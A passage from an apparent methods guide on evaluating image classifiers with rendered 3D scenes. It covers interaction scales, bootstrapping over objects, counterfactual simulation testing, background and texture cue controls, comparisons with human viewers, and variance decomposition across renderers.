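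| Ratio of error rates | 8% × 45/30 = 12% errors | 88% |

Some interactions don't depend on the scale. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes it disappear, and point out that no transformation can remove one in which an effect reverses direction. Suppose accuracy falls from 85% to 60% on renders and from 80% to 75% on photographs. The model is more accurate on renders before the change and less accurate on them after it, so the effect of rendering has reversed, and the drop on renders is larger on any scale that preserves the order of accuracies. The mug example has no such reversal, and its interaction is zero on some scale.

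Roth and Sant'Anna's work implies that, with four accuracies, assuming a constant gap is safe on every scale in only two cases: the renders match the photographs in both conditions, or the factor affects neither renders nor photographs. Roth and Sant'Anna also show that yes-or-no outcomes don't raise this problem, but that result applies only to relabelling individual outcomes, such as counting a correct answer as 10 instead of 1. Converting an average accuracy to log-odds can still change the conclusion, as in the mug example.

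If R₀ equals P₀, every scale gives the same answer about whether the drop is larger on renders, because only R₁ and P₁ are left to compare. Improving the renderer until the baseline accuracies are close therefore makes the choice of scale less important. If they remain far apart, the tester should choose the scale by what the result is for. Berrington de González and Cox consider ease of interpretation more important than making an interaction disappear. In a lung cancer study they use as an example, smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and people exposed to both had 43.1 times. The combined risk was much closer to the 30.9 expected if the two risks added than to the 221 expected if they multiplied. The additive scale was more useful because the researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers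 needed special help to stop smoking, which depends on how many cases that help would prevent.

By the same reasoning, someone who needs to know how many more mugs a robot will miss should use percentage points. Log-odds are a better default for judging whether the renderer changes how strongly the factor affects the model, because they partly adjust for different starting accuracies. The tester should choose before seeing the results, report all four accuracies, and give D on both scales. If the signs disagree, as they do for the mugs, it would be wrong to claim that the renderer exaggerates the effect. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), a study of mental health patients simulated by language models, includes a similar check. Its questionnaire scores were capped at 24, so the researchers repeated their analysis in log-odds to see whether the cap had created the interaction.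 The interaction's share of the variance fell only from 1.31% to 1.02%.

Log-odds don't help when a score reaches 100%, as it did for the lemon in 3DB's baseline test, because they are then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of both correct and incorrect answers. That makes the calculation possible, but it can't detect a loss of margin that was too small to change any answer. A smaller object or a more distant camera would make the test harder, so that such a loss could lower accuracy, provided the tester makes the same change in the photographs.

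### Resampling whole objects

Treating every render as independent can badly understate the uncertainty in D. Suppose a tester renders 30 mugs from 100 slightly different directions each, giving 3,000 images, and the model gets 70% right. If the images were independent, the 95% interval would be about ±1.6 points. But renders of one mug share its shape and texture, so the model tends to get many of them right or many wrong. This increases the variance by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per object and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same object. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.3, the interval widens to about ±9 points.

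A bootstrap over objects takes this into account. The tester draws 30 mugs at random from the 30, with replacement, so some mugs may appear more than once and others not at all. The tester includes every image of each drawn mug, in all four cells, and counts those images once for each time the mug was drawn. The tester then recalculates the four accuracies and D. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the D values give the interval. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) does the same with charts, resampling them 5,000 times and keeping all the questions about each chart together.

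Keeping the four cells together also lets much of the variation between mugs cancel in D, because a mug that is hard to recognize usually lowers the accuracy in all four. If the photographs show different mugs from the renders, the tester has to resample the two sets separately and loses this benefit. With only a handful of objects, the interval tends to be too narrow either way.

### Counterfactual Simulation Testing

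The best-known attempt to get around the rendering gap by comparing changes in accuracy is *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022), which uses only rendered images. It tests whether ConvNeXt or Swin networks cope better with changes in a scene. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of an image from small neighbouring patches. Swin is a transformer, which learns how much each part of an image should draw on other parts. The two families form five pairs, and the networks in each pair have nearly the same size and ImageNet accuracy.

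The team built the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset (NVD), which contains 272,000 renders of 92 objects on a table in a simulated kitchen. Each object appears under 27 lighting environments, from dim to overexposed. In separate sweeps, the team turned the object, moved the camera around it, raised the camera from level to directly overhead, shrank the object to a fifth of its size, and slid another object in front of it. The results table lists accuracies in percent, with ConvNeXt first and Swin second. Top-1 accuracy is how often the correct class is the network's first choice, and top-5 accuracy is how often it is among the first five.

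| Pair | ImageNet photographs, top-1 | NVD renders, top-1 | NVD renders, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 82.1 / 81.2 | 24.7 / 21.1 | 46.7 / 41.1 |
| Small | 83.1 / 83.2 | 27.7 / 22.1 | 50.0 / 42.9 |
| Base | 83.8 / 83.5 | 23.5 / 22.7 | 50.2 / 45.2 |
| Base, more training data | 85.8 / 85.2 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 58.9 / 56.6 |
| Large, more training data | 86.6 / 86.3 | 43.1 / 36.3 | 67.6 / 61.4 |

Top-1 scores are 44 to 61 points lower on NVD than on ImageNet, but this difference doesn't measure the effect of rendering alone, because the NVD averages include tiny, hidden and oddly turned objects. With objects at full size, ConvNeXt Large reached 93.8% top-5 accuracy and Swin Large reached 90.5%.

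Much of the top-1 loss comes from the dining table that every object stood on, because ImageNet has a class for dining tables. The networks sometimes ranked "dining table" above the object even when they gave the object a high probability. This counts as an error, although it is a reasonable description of the image. Ruiz and colleagues therefore used top-5 scoring in their main comparisons and judged the top-1 curves too noisy to support conclusions. However, an object can drop from first place to fifth without changing the top-5 score. A tester building a new scene could avoid the dining-table problem by leaving out any other object that has its own class.

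To compare the networks despite their different accuracies on renders, the team measured the "proportion of correct conserved predictions". Let s stand for one object under one lighting, x(s, θ) for its render with the factor at value θ, and θ₀ for the baseline. Let S be the set of object and lighting combinations that network f gets right at baseline, and |S| their number. In slightly simplified notation,

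C(θ) = (1/|S|) Σ 1[f(x(s, θ)) = f(x(s, θ₀))],

where the sum runs over S and 1[·] is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 otherwise. C(θ) is the share of correct baseline answers that survive the change. With top-5 scoring, an answer survives if the correct class stays among the first five. Anything the network can't recognize even in an easy render drops out of the calculation, which is how Ruiz and colleagues hoped to set the rendering gap aside.

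When the camera moved from the baseline elevation of 45 degrees to directly overhead, the best network, the Large ConvNeXt, kept about 73% of its correct answers. Every ConvNeXt kept more than its Swin counterpart in views from above. ConvNeXt also did better on average when the object turned, and in three of the five pairs when it shrank. Swin did better when another object hid most of the target. Larger networks and those with more training data kept more of their correct answers across the five sweeps. The team repeated the rotation sweep after training the networks further on renders and found much the same pattern.

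Moving the camera around the object also changed how its visible side was lit. ConvNeXt's lead was smaller when the object turned in front of a fixed camera, so lighting may account for part of ConvNeXt's lead when the camera moved.

The error bars show standard deviations from 100 bootstrap resamples. Each setting has 2,484 combinations of object and lighting, but these come from only 92 objects in 17 classes, including 15 pillows and one microwave. If the resampling drew individual images instead of whole objects, the bars are too short. However the resampling was done, any conclusion about microwaves would rest on one object.

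### What conserved predictions leave in

C(θ) differs from a drop in accuracy because it ignores answers that change from wrong to right. In the mug example, accuracy on renders falls from 70% to 55%, which could mean the model keeps 75% of its correct answers and gets 8% of its earlier failures right. In the NVD occlusion sweep, some wrong answers did become correct when a blocking object entered the picture.

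Because of recoveries, C(θ) can also fall when the factor does no harm overall. Suppose moving the camera slightly leaves accuracy at 70% but changes which images the model gets right. If the model keeps 90% of its correct answers, it must recover about 23% of its failures, and C(θ) shows a loss of 10% although accuracy hasn't changed. The tester can estimate this background loss by first measuring C after a trivial change, such as turning the camera by one degree.

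Each network also has its own set S, so C(θ) is computed on different images for each network. Suppose there are 60 easy objects and 40 hard ones, and after some change any network keeps 90% of its correct answers on easy objects and 50% on hard ones. Network A recognizes only the easy objects at baseline, so its C is 90%. Network B recognizes all 100 at baseline and keeps 54 easy and 20 hard ones, so its C is 74%. B looks less robust, although it behaves like A on the easy objects and recognizes more objects after the change.

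In the NVD comparison, this bias probably works against ConvNeXt, which tends to recognize more of the renders. The bias is small for the Large pair in the size sweep. If ConvNeXt recognized every image that Swin did, the images only ConvNeXt recognized would make up just 3.5% of its set, so they could lower its C by at most 3.5 points.

The tester can fix this by scoring all networks only on the images that every one of them got right at baseline. In the example above, both networks then still get 90% of those images right. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of deliberately altered images, repeated its analysis on the 327 images that all 18 of its networks had classified correctly, and the trends held. The shared set contains the easier images and shrinks with each weak network the tester adds, so the tester should report its size next to the result, along with each network's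 accuracy on the full set.

How a model responds to a change varies a lot between images. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) looked at images that a model had misclassified before any alteration. In one of the paper's two test domains, the model repeated its wrong answer after the alteration 61% of the time if most models outside its group had made the same mistake, but 27% of the time if few had. These figures concern wrong answers, but they suggest that two models with different starting sets may differ in C simply because of the images in those sets.

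A shared set of images doesn't remove the interaction. If a mug's 3D model looks fine from the side but has a badly made interior, every network may recognize it from the side and fail from above. The mug then belongs in the shared set, and the failures from above count as an effect of viewpoint, even though the networks might recognize a real mug from that angle.

Even a constant loss of margin can affect C. Suppose that a photograph of an upright mug has a margin of 3, that rendering lowers the margin by 1, and that laying the mug on its side lowers it by 2.5. The upright render has a margin of 2, so the model gets it right and the image enters S. With the mug on its side, the photograph still has a margin of 0.5, but the render has a margin of −0.5 and the model fails. Rendering lowers the margin by the same amount in both positions, yet C records a failure that wouldn't occur with photographs.

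This matters for the comparison of ConvNeXt with Swin. Swin scored lower on NVD in all five pairs despite nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. If renders leave Swin with smaller margins, it will get more answers wrong after any change of viewpoint or size, and ConvNeXt will look more robust even if the two would do equally well on photographs. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that results from simulation are hard to carry over to the real world. They did not test the models on photographs that vary the same factors, so smaller margins could still explain the viewpoint and size results.

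The occlusion result is better supported. Smaller margins would put Swin at a disadvantage, yet it did better when the target was mostly hidden. The team also deleted random patches from real ImageNet photographs. Swin again did slightly better, and its lead grew as they deleted more of the image. Deleting patches only roughly imitates an object blocking the view, but that test involved no renderer.

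### Two sets of images with the same artifacts

Testers can sometimes avoid comparing artificial images with ordinary ones. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, fish and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Cutting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, so a model might fail on a pasted dog for reasons unrelated to the new background.

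The team therefore made two pasted versions. In Mixed-Same, a dog goes onto the background of another dog photograph. In Mixed-Rand, it goes onto the background of a photograph from a randomly chosen class. Both versions went through the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, which the team calls the background gap, mostly reflects whether the background fits the object. The results for two copies of ResNet-50 show why the extra set is worth making:

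| Training data | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Original minus Mixed-Same | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Larger nine-class set | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 6.4 | 14.3 |

From the original photographs to Mixed-Rand, both networks lose about 20 points, so a tester without Mixed-Same would conclude that they depend on backgrounds equally. In fact the network trained on nine classes loses more than twice as much to unsuitable backgrounds, while the other loses more to the pasting itself. (Part of the loss on Mixed-Same may come from separating the object from its own background, for instance when a dog ends up floating above a lawn.)

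A network trained on Mixed-Rand images is a useful check on the background gap. The backgrounds in those images are unrelated to the class, so the network should have almost no gap. It scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. A network trained on the same number of ordinary photographs scored 73.8% and 53.6%.

Xiao and colleagues did not use the control for every claim. They estimated that classifiers need the background for about 35% of images by comparing results on the originals with results on Mixed-Rand. The accuracy of the network trained on ordinary photographs had already fallen from 86.0% to 73.8% on Mixed-Same, so pasting may account for some of that 35%.

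Mixed-Same can also change how we interpret newer results. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares a new method for training an image encoder on captioned pictures with two established methods, including SigLIP. The new encoder lost 17.2 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand and SigLIP lost 18.1, but they lost 6.0 and 7.0 points on Mixed-Same, which leaves background gaps of 11.3 and 11.1. The new encoder's small advantage on Mixed-Rand therefore comes from coping better with pasted images, not with unfamiliar backgrounds. More pre-training doesn't seem to remove the dependence on backgrounds, since *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found larger background gaps in encoders such as DINOv2 than in standard networks trained only on ImageNet.

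The match between the two sets is close but imperfect. About one in nine Mixed-Rand backgrounds should come from the object's own class by chance, which makes the gap slightly too small. The rough edges of the cut-outs could also be more visible in Mixed-Rand, since a fish may blend into another underwater scene but stand out against grass. And a model may rely more on the background when the object is damaged than when it is intact. The gap would then overstate how much the model relies on backgrounds in ordinary photographs.

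The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how the model responds to the background. *DECAF* (You, 2026) examined 72 models on these images by gradually revealing matched pairs of pictures and tracking the difference in the model's output. The difference could build towards its final value, move in the opposite direction for a while, or appear along the way and vanish by the end. Among cases with nearly the same total response, the size of that response alone correctly identified the behaviour found by separate tests only 35.0% of the time, about the same as guessing among three options. Splitting the response into those three parts raised the figure to 96.4%.

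With a renderer, a tester can build a similar comparison without cutting anything out. For example, the tester can render a mug and a hammer in both a kitchen, where the mug fits, and a workshop, where the hammer fits. The workshop may be darker or less well modelled, but that affects both objects. The tester adds the mug's accuracy in the kitchen to the hammer's in the workshop, then subtracts the accuracies for the two swapped pairings. If each scene raises or lowers accuracy by the same amount for both objects, those effects cancel and the remainder measures the benefit of a fitting background. Using several objects and scenes of each kind would keep one odd combination from skewing the result.

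The same method works for textures, since the tester can repaint an object with a pattern from its own class or from another. It doesn't work for pose, because turning a bus over exposes surfaces that were hidden before, so there is no image of the bus in a familiar pose with the same rendering flaws to compare it with.

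## Checking whether the errors follow the factor

A drop in accuracy shows only that a model is sensitive to a factor, and most of the five explanations of a failure predict such a drop. The shortcut explanation also predicts which wrong answers the model will give. For example, a classifier that recognizes animals by skin pattern should call a zebra-striped teapot a zebra and a leopard-spotted teapot a leopard, whereas one that performs poorly on strange teapots in general should give both about the same mixture of wrong labels.

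### Counting labels for each version of the cue

The tester picks a feature that might act as a cue, such as surface pattern, and renders every view once with each version of it. The 3D model, pose, camera, lights and background stay the same. Before running the model, the tester writes down the label that each version should attract. The model must have that label among its classes. ImageNet has no class for cows, for instance, so cowhide could at best attract a relative such as "ox". The tester then counts the answers separately for each version. This table gives invented results for two classifiers on 100 views of a teapot:

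| Classifier | Surface | "Teapot" | "Zebra" | "Leopard" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| A | Zebra stripes | 10 | 45 | 3 | 42 |
| A | Leopard spots | 12 | 2 | 40 | 46 |
| B | Original | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | Zebra stripes | 10 | 6 | 5 | 79 |
| B | Leopard spots | 12 | 5 | 7 | 76 |

The two classifiers have the same accuracy on every surface. But A outputs "zebra" 45 times for stripes and twice for spots, a difference of 43. For "leopard", its difference is 37. B's differences are 1 and 2. B outputs a few animal labels for either pattern, so an unusual surface may make those labels slightly more likely, but the particular pattern has little effect.

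The tester also needs to know which wrong labels the model gave for the original surface. Suppose 15 of B's 20 baseline errors were "lampshade". If "lampshade" also makes up most of B's errors on the repainted teapots, the new surface has mainly made an existing confusion more common, and that confusion probably comes from the teapot's shape, the pose or the renderer.

To check whether the match between surfaces and labels could be chance, the tester can randomly swap the surface names within each object, recount, and see how often the shuffled data match at least as well as the real data. As in the bootstrap over objects, all views of one object with one surface have to be renamed together. With two surfaces, five teapots allow only 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, so even a perfect match would arise by chance 1 time in 32.

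The model should be free to choose among all its labels. The standard test of shape against texture, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2018, counts only a preselected set of classes. It uses "cue-conflict" images, made by a neural network that repaints a picture of one class with the texture of another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that if a model's top three answers are rabbit, cat and dog, and only cat and dog count, the test records "cat" even though the model's answer was "rabbit". For convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, an average of 4% of unrestricted answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. With the restricted labels, the averages were 20% and 30%. The restriction doubled the share of answers that seemed to follow one of the cues, from a quarter to a half.

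Kim and colleagues also object to reporting only the ratio of shape answers to texture answers. A model that follows shape on 8% of images and texture on 2% gets the same ratio as one that follows shape on 80% and texture on 20%. A tester should report both percentages.

### Liquids in a mug

The *3DB* framework records which part of an object's surface each pixel of a render shows, so the researchers began their mug experiment by measuring ResNet-18's accuracy when each part of the mug was visible. Accuracy was lower when the inside of the mug was visible. Coffee mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so the researchers suspected that the classifier relied partly on the contents.

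They wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered a grid of mixtures from viewpoints that showed the interior. The classifier gave the same label for every mixture at only 20.7% of viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. As water or milk replaced the coffee, its predictions shifted towards "bucket", "cup" or "pill bottle".

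The 20.7% figure measures how sensitive the label was to changes in the mixture, but not the direction in which it changed. Prediction stability, which Ruiz and colleagues also considered, counts any change of label, and here a single change among all the mixtures made a viewpoint unstable. If there were 20 other mixtures and each left the label unchanged 92.5% of the time, independently of the rest, only 21% of viewpoints would be stable. Similar mixtures won't give independent results, but stability still tends to fall as the tester adds more of them. The classifier had also rarely recognized this mug in the baseline test. Its scores for several kinds of container may have been nearly equal, so that a small change in the image could switch the label.

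The labels are better evidence. The team's hypothesis implied that coffee would make "coffee mug" more likely, and it did. The shift towards "bucket" also fits, since buckets often hold water, but that explanation came after the result. "Pill bottle" is harder to connect with any of the liquids, although an opaque white surface might look like a plastic lid. "Cup" is a separate ImageNet class and a fair description of a mug of milk, so some of the shift may not be an error.

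Rendering both coffee and water in both a mug and a bucket would make the result more convincing. If coffee makes "coffee mug" more likely for the bucket too, the liquid is acting as a cue regardless of the container. Testing more mugs would also help, because the experiment used one mug in one virtual studio.

### Animal skins on household objects

*3DB* tested the effect of texture by rendering objects with the skins of seven animals (cow, crocodile, elephant, leopard, snake, tiger and zebra) in a variety of poses and camera positions. It reports using eight objects, and so 56 combinations, but lists ten, including a mug, a teapot, a lemon and a hammer. Among images that ResNet-18 had classified correctly with the original surface, accuracy fell by 90% to 95%, and the fall was about the same for every skin. The wrong labels matched the skin more often than the object.

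The pitcher was an exception, because its most common label across the seven skins was "vase", a mistake about shape. The team suggests that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the classifier had to learn their shape. The fall in accuracy alone would not have distinguished the pitcher from objects whose labels followed the skin.

Repainting an object removes its original surface and adds a misleading one, and either change could lower accuracy. A lemon in elephant skin, for example, has lost the yellow peel that helped identify it. The tester can separate the two effects by adding a plain grey version. If the classifier recognizes the grey lemon but not the one in elephant skin, the skin must have overridden the evidence of shape. If it fails on both, it needed the original surface. A scrambled skin, with the same colours and contrast but no recognizable pattern,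 would also be a useful comparison, much like the Mixed-Same backgrounds described earlier.

### What a general rendering gap can't explain

A general rendering gap doesn't readily account for errors that follow the cue, because the striped and spotted teapots come from the same renderer, with the same mesh and lights. To see why, write the model's score for class c, when the surface is v, as a sum of three parts:

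s_c(v) = a_c + g_c + b_c(v).

Here a_c comes from the object's shape, g_c from the synthetic look and b_c(v) from the surface. Take the lead of "zebra" over "leopard" on stripes (Z) and subtract the same lead on spots (L):

[s_zebra(Z) − s_leopard(Z)] − [s_zebra(L) − s_leopard(L)].

The terms a_c and g_c are the same on both surfaces, so they cancel and leave only the effect of the surface. A synthetic look might make the model call every teapot a zebra, but it wouldn't make the label switch to "leopard" when the pattern changes. Scores in real networks aren't exactly additive, but the reasoning holds as long as the synthetic look affects both versions in roughly the same way.

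Even so, the same errors might not occur on photographs. As in the earlier example of the mug on its side, the synthetic look may have shrunk the margin so much that the new surface was enough to cause an error. The stripes would then determine which wrong label the classifier gave, but it would still recognize a striped teapot in a photograph. Directed errors are therefore good evidence that the model uses the cue, but weaker evidence of how often the cue would mislead it on photographs.

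The renderer may also draw one version of the cue badly. If the milk looks like solid white plastic, "pill bottle" is a reasonable label, and the classifier might label real milk differently. Rendering the milk with another material model would test this.

The new texture may have hidden the object's shape. Kim and colleagues give the example of a cue-conflict image with a keyboard's shape and an elephant's texture, in which the keyboard is unrecognizable. They asked 88 people to name the shape or texture in such images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. In the team's own images, which show one clear cue at a time, it was 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. When people can no longer recognize the shape, a model that follows the texture may be using the only evidence left.

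The position of the texture also matters. Cue-conflict images usually have the texture on the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as training on restyled images did. This objection applies less to *3DB*, where the animal skins covered only the object.

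When two cues conflict, a network can also follow one that matters little on ordinary images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the network may follow that cue because it is conspicuous, and they measure reliance by suppressing one kind of information at a time. They tested 20 people and several networks on photographs from 16 broad classes. To suppress texture, they smoothed the image with a filter that mostly preserves edges. To suppress shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3×3 grid for overall shape and a 6×6 grid for local shape. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture, 83% without overall shape and 28% without local shape. People kept 76% without local shape, and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%.

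This comparison probably understates the importance of texture. By the team's measures, a nearly identical filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape, so the networks lost much more shape than texture. The distinction still helps in interpreting *3DB*, whose results show that an animal skin can override an object's shape, but not how much the classifier relies on texture when the two agree.

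Counting labels works for cues that point to a class, such as texture, background or nearby objects. It is less useful for pose, light and distance, because an overturned bus doesn't suggest any particular wrong answer. A tester who varies these factors needs another way to show that a failure doesn't come from the renderer.

### Failures when training and test renders match

One way is to train the networks on renders too. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) did this with about half a million images of 3D models from 11 categories, with 40 models per category and 1,000 images per model. They gave every object the same matte material and kept the background constant. Ten numbers described the camera, including its position, direction, tilt and field of view, and 11 described each of the one to four lights, including its position,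 direction, size and colour. The team drew all these settings at random in the same way for every category, so neither the camera nor the lighting gave any clue to the label.

The test images came from the same renderer and the same distribution of settings as the training images, so there was no rendering gap. The networks still made many mistakes. A ResNet-18 was right on 75% of new images of the 3D models it had trained on, and on 70% of images of unfamiliar models. Its errors showed no clear pattern across camera settings. For example, upside-down objects were not a particular problem, presumably because the training set had as many of them as upright ones.

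The team then looked for failures close to images that a network had classified correctly. Their method, CMA-Search, uses an evolutionary algorithm:

1. Start from the camera settings of a correctly classified image.
2. Draw a group of nearby settings from a multivariate normal distribution, render each one and run the network on it.
3. Stop if the network misclassifies any of the new images.
4. Otherwise, keep the settings that brought the network closest to an error, and use them to update the distribution's mean and covariance.
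5. Repeat for up to 15 rounds, without leaving the range of settings used in training.

The covariance determines which directions the search spreads in, so the search can concentrate on the changes that do the most harm. The same procedure works for the lights. In the table, "found" is the percentage of starting images for which the search reached a failure, and "change" is the average distance to that failure as a percentage of the range of settings.

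| Network | Accuracy, familiar 3D models | Camera: found | Camera: change | Lights: found | Lights: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.8% | 42% | 6.5% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.8% | 36% | 5.4% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.3% | 40% | 7.0% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.2% | 25% | 6.7% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.3% | 65% | 4.6% |
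| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.3% | 51% | 4.5% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.2% | 55% | 4.5% |

The last three networks are transformers. The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are designed to be less sensitive to sideways shifts of the image. That seems to have helped, but the search still found a nearby failure for about half of their correct answers.

These failures count as fragility because there is no rendering gap and no obvious shortcut. Lost information is an unlikely cause, because the network had recognized the object from almost the same position. The percentages come from a deliberate search for failures, so they are not failure rates, and each of the ten repetitions used only 20 starting images. The ordinary error rate also explains part of the result. If a quarter of all views fail and the failures are scattered everywhere, a successful view will often have a failure nearby,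 and the least accurate networks did have the most nearby failures.

The networks may also have had too few examples. Dividing the range of each of the ten camera settings in half makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the 1,000 training images of an object provide about one per combination, before accounting for changes in lighting. The images covered all views equally but thinly. Madan and colleagues saw the same difficulty when networks had a simpler task, separating two groups of random points. When the number of dimensions rose from 20 to 100, networks needed almost 100 times as many points to become robust. Adding 20,000 of the discovered failures to 100,000 training points did not help.

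These results show that small changes of view can cause errors even in a network trained on renders, but not that a network trained on photographs fails for the same reason. The team also applied the search to ImageNet photographs, using a neural network to generate slightly different views, and found errors in a ResNet-18 and in CLIP. However, they give examples instead of rates, and the generated views may contain artifacts of their own.

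### Testing people on the same renders

If a render doesn't show enough to identify the object, people should fail on it too. The tester can show people the same images, at the same resolution and with the same answer choices, and set aside the ones they can't recognize. Missing information doesn't explain the networks' errors on the remaining images.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) did this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered one 3D model for each of 51 ImageNet classes without a background, both upright and in 180 random rotations. They used an EfficientNet classifier only to select images. For each object, they chose the upright view, a rotated view EfficientNet had recognized and, where there was one, a rotated view it had not. This gave 147 images. Viewers chose between the correct label and a wrong label taken from EfficientNet's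 answers. For the vision networks, the team compared the scores of those two classes.

The 24 human participants saw each image for 40 or 150 milliseconds, then saw flickering coloured noise to stop further processing. They later saw the same images with no time limit. In the table, 50% is chance level.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
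| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The rotated images contained enough information to choose the right label, so lost information can't explain the networks' failures on this task. Gemini's score supports the same conclusion. Gemini's training data may have included the 3D models, which were available online, but people had no such advantage.

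With only two options, a viewer who guesses is right half the time. If a viewer recognizes a share k of the images and guesses on the rest, the accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the accuracy minus 1. By this formula, people without a time limit recognize about 98% of the images and the vision networks about 34%, a much wider gap than in the raw scores. But seeing the options makes the task easier for people. Someone who couldn't name a rotated stretcher unaided may recognize it after reading "stretcher" and "matchstick". To find out whether people could do what a classifier normally does, which is choose among 1,000 classes, a tester should ask them to name the object before showing any options, or at least let them answer "not clear", as Burgert and colleagues did.

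Viewing time changes the conclusion. At 40 milliseconds, people did about as badly on rotated objects as the vision networks. If that had been the only condition tested, the renders might have seemed too ambiguous. A test for lost information should give people as long as they want, which was about two seconds here. Short exposures are useful instead for comparing networks with the earliest stages of human vision.

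Even at 40 milliseconds, people and networks tended to fail on different images. The team measured this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the share of images on which two viewers were both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would match on 58% of images by chance, so if they matched on 79%, κ would be 0.5. Networks' errors were more consistent with one another's than with people's. The networks also scored 80.0% on the rotated images that EfficientNet had recognized but 54.2% on those it had missed, whereas people did about equally well on both.

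The team had chosen nearly half of the rotated images because a network had failed on them, which made the networks look worse. But the gap between people and the networks remains without those images. On the rotated views that EfficientNet had recognized, people were nearly always right, while the best of the five vision networks scored 82%.

Averages over the whole set are more reliable than judgments of single images. About four people saw each rotated image in each condition, and four people guessing would all be right one time in 16. A tester who wants to exclude individual renders needs more viewers for each.

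Artifacts that people overlook can still affect a network, so people's success doesn't rule out a problem with the renderer. Ollikka and colleagues partly checked for this by testing the five vision networks on objects turned by no more than 10 degrees. The networks scored between 91.1% and 100%, so the synthetic look was not enough to make them fail on nearly upright objects. But this check can't detect failures caused by badly modelled surfaces that only larger rotations expose.

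## Changing the renderer or adapting the model

A tester who can't take photographs has two other options for a factor like pose, where counting wrong labels doesn't help. One is to keep the model fixed and change how the software renders the images, which tests whether the drop in accuracy depends on a particular renderer. The other is to train the model on renders in the baseline condition until it has adapted to their look, then repeat the sweep.

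### Splitting the variance between factor and renderer

Suppose a tester renders the same mugs with a rasterizer, with a path tracer, and with the rasterizer again under randomly chosen lights. In the baseline condition the mugs stand upright and have a matte surface. The tester then lays them on their sides and, separately, gives the upright mugs a glossy glaze. These accuracies are invented:

| Renderer | Baseline | On its side | Drop (points) | Glossy | Drop (points) |
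|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasterizer | 70% | 52% | 18 | 36% | 34 |
| Path tracer | 82% | 66% | 16 | 80% | 2 |
| Rasterizer, random lights | 76% | 56% | 20 | 58% | 18 |
| Mean | 76% | 58% | 18 | 58% | 18 |

Both factors lower accuracy by 18 points on average, but only the drops for pose are similar across renderers. A two-way analysis of variance measures the difference. For pose, the six accuracies have a mean of 67%, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 662. This total has three parts:

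- **Factor:** the means of the two conditions, 76% and 58%, each lie 9 points from 67%. Over three renderers, that gives 3 × (9² + 9²) = 486.
- **Renderer:** the three renderers average 61%, 74% and 66% over the two conditions, which gives 2 × (6² + 7² + 1²) = 172.
- **Interaction:** the remaining 4 is half the sum of the squared distances between each renderer's drop and the average drop, (0² + 2² + 2²)/2.

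The same calculation for gloss gives 486 for the factor, 784 for the renderer and 256 for the interaction. The interaction is less than 1% as large as the factor's part for pose, but 53% as large for gloss. The renderer's part doesn't undermine either result, because it only means that accuracy is generally higher with some renderers than with others. Accuracy hardly drops with the glossy glaze in the path tracer, so the tester should suspect the rasterizer's imitation of reflections before concluding that the model has trouble with shiny mugs.

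These comparisons need many images. With 100 independent images per cell, each drop would have a standard error of about 7 points, and chance alone could produce an apparent interaction. Resampling whole mugs, as described earlier, gives a valid confidence interval here too.

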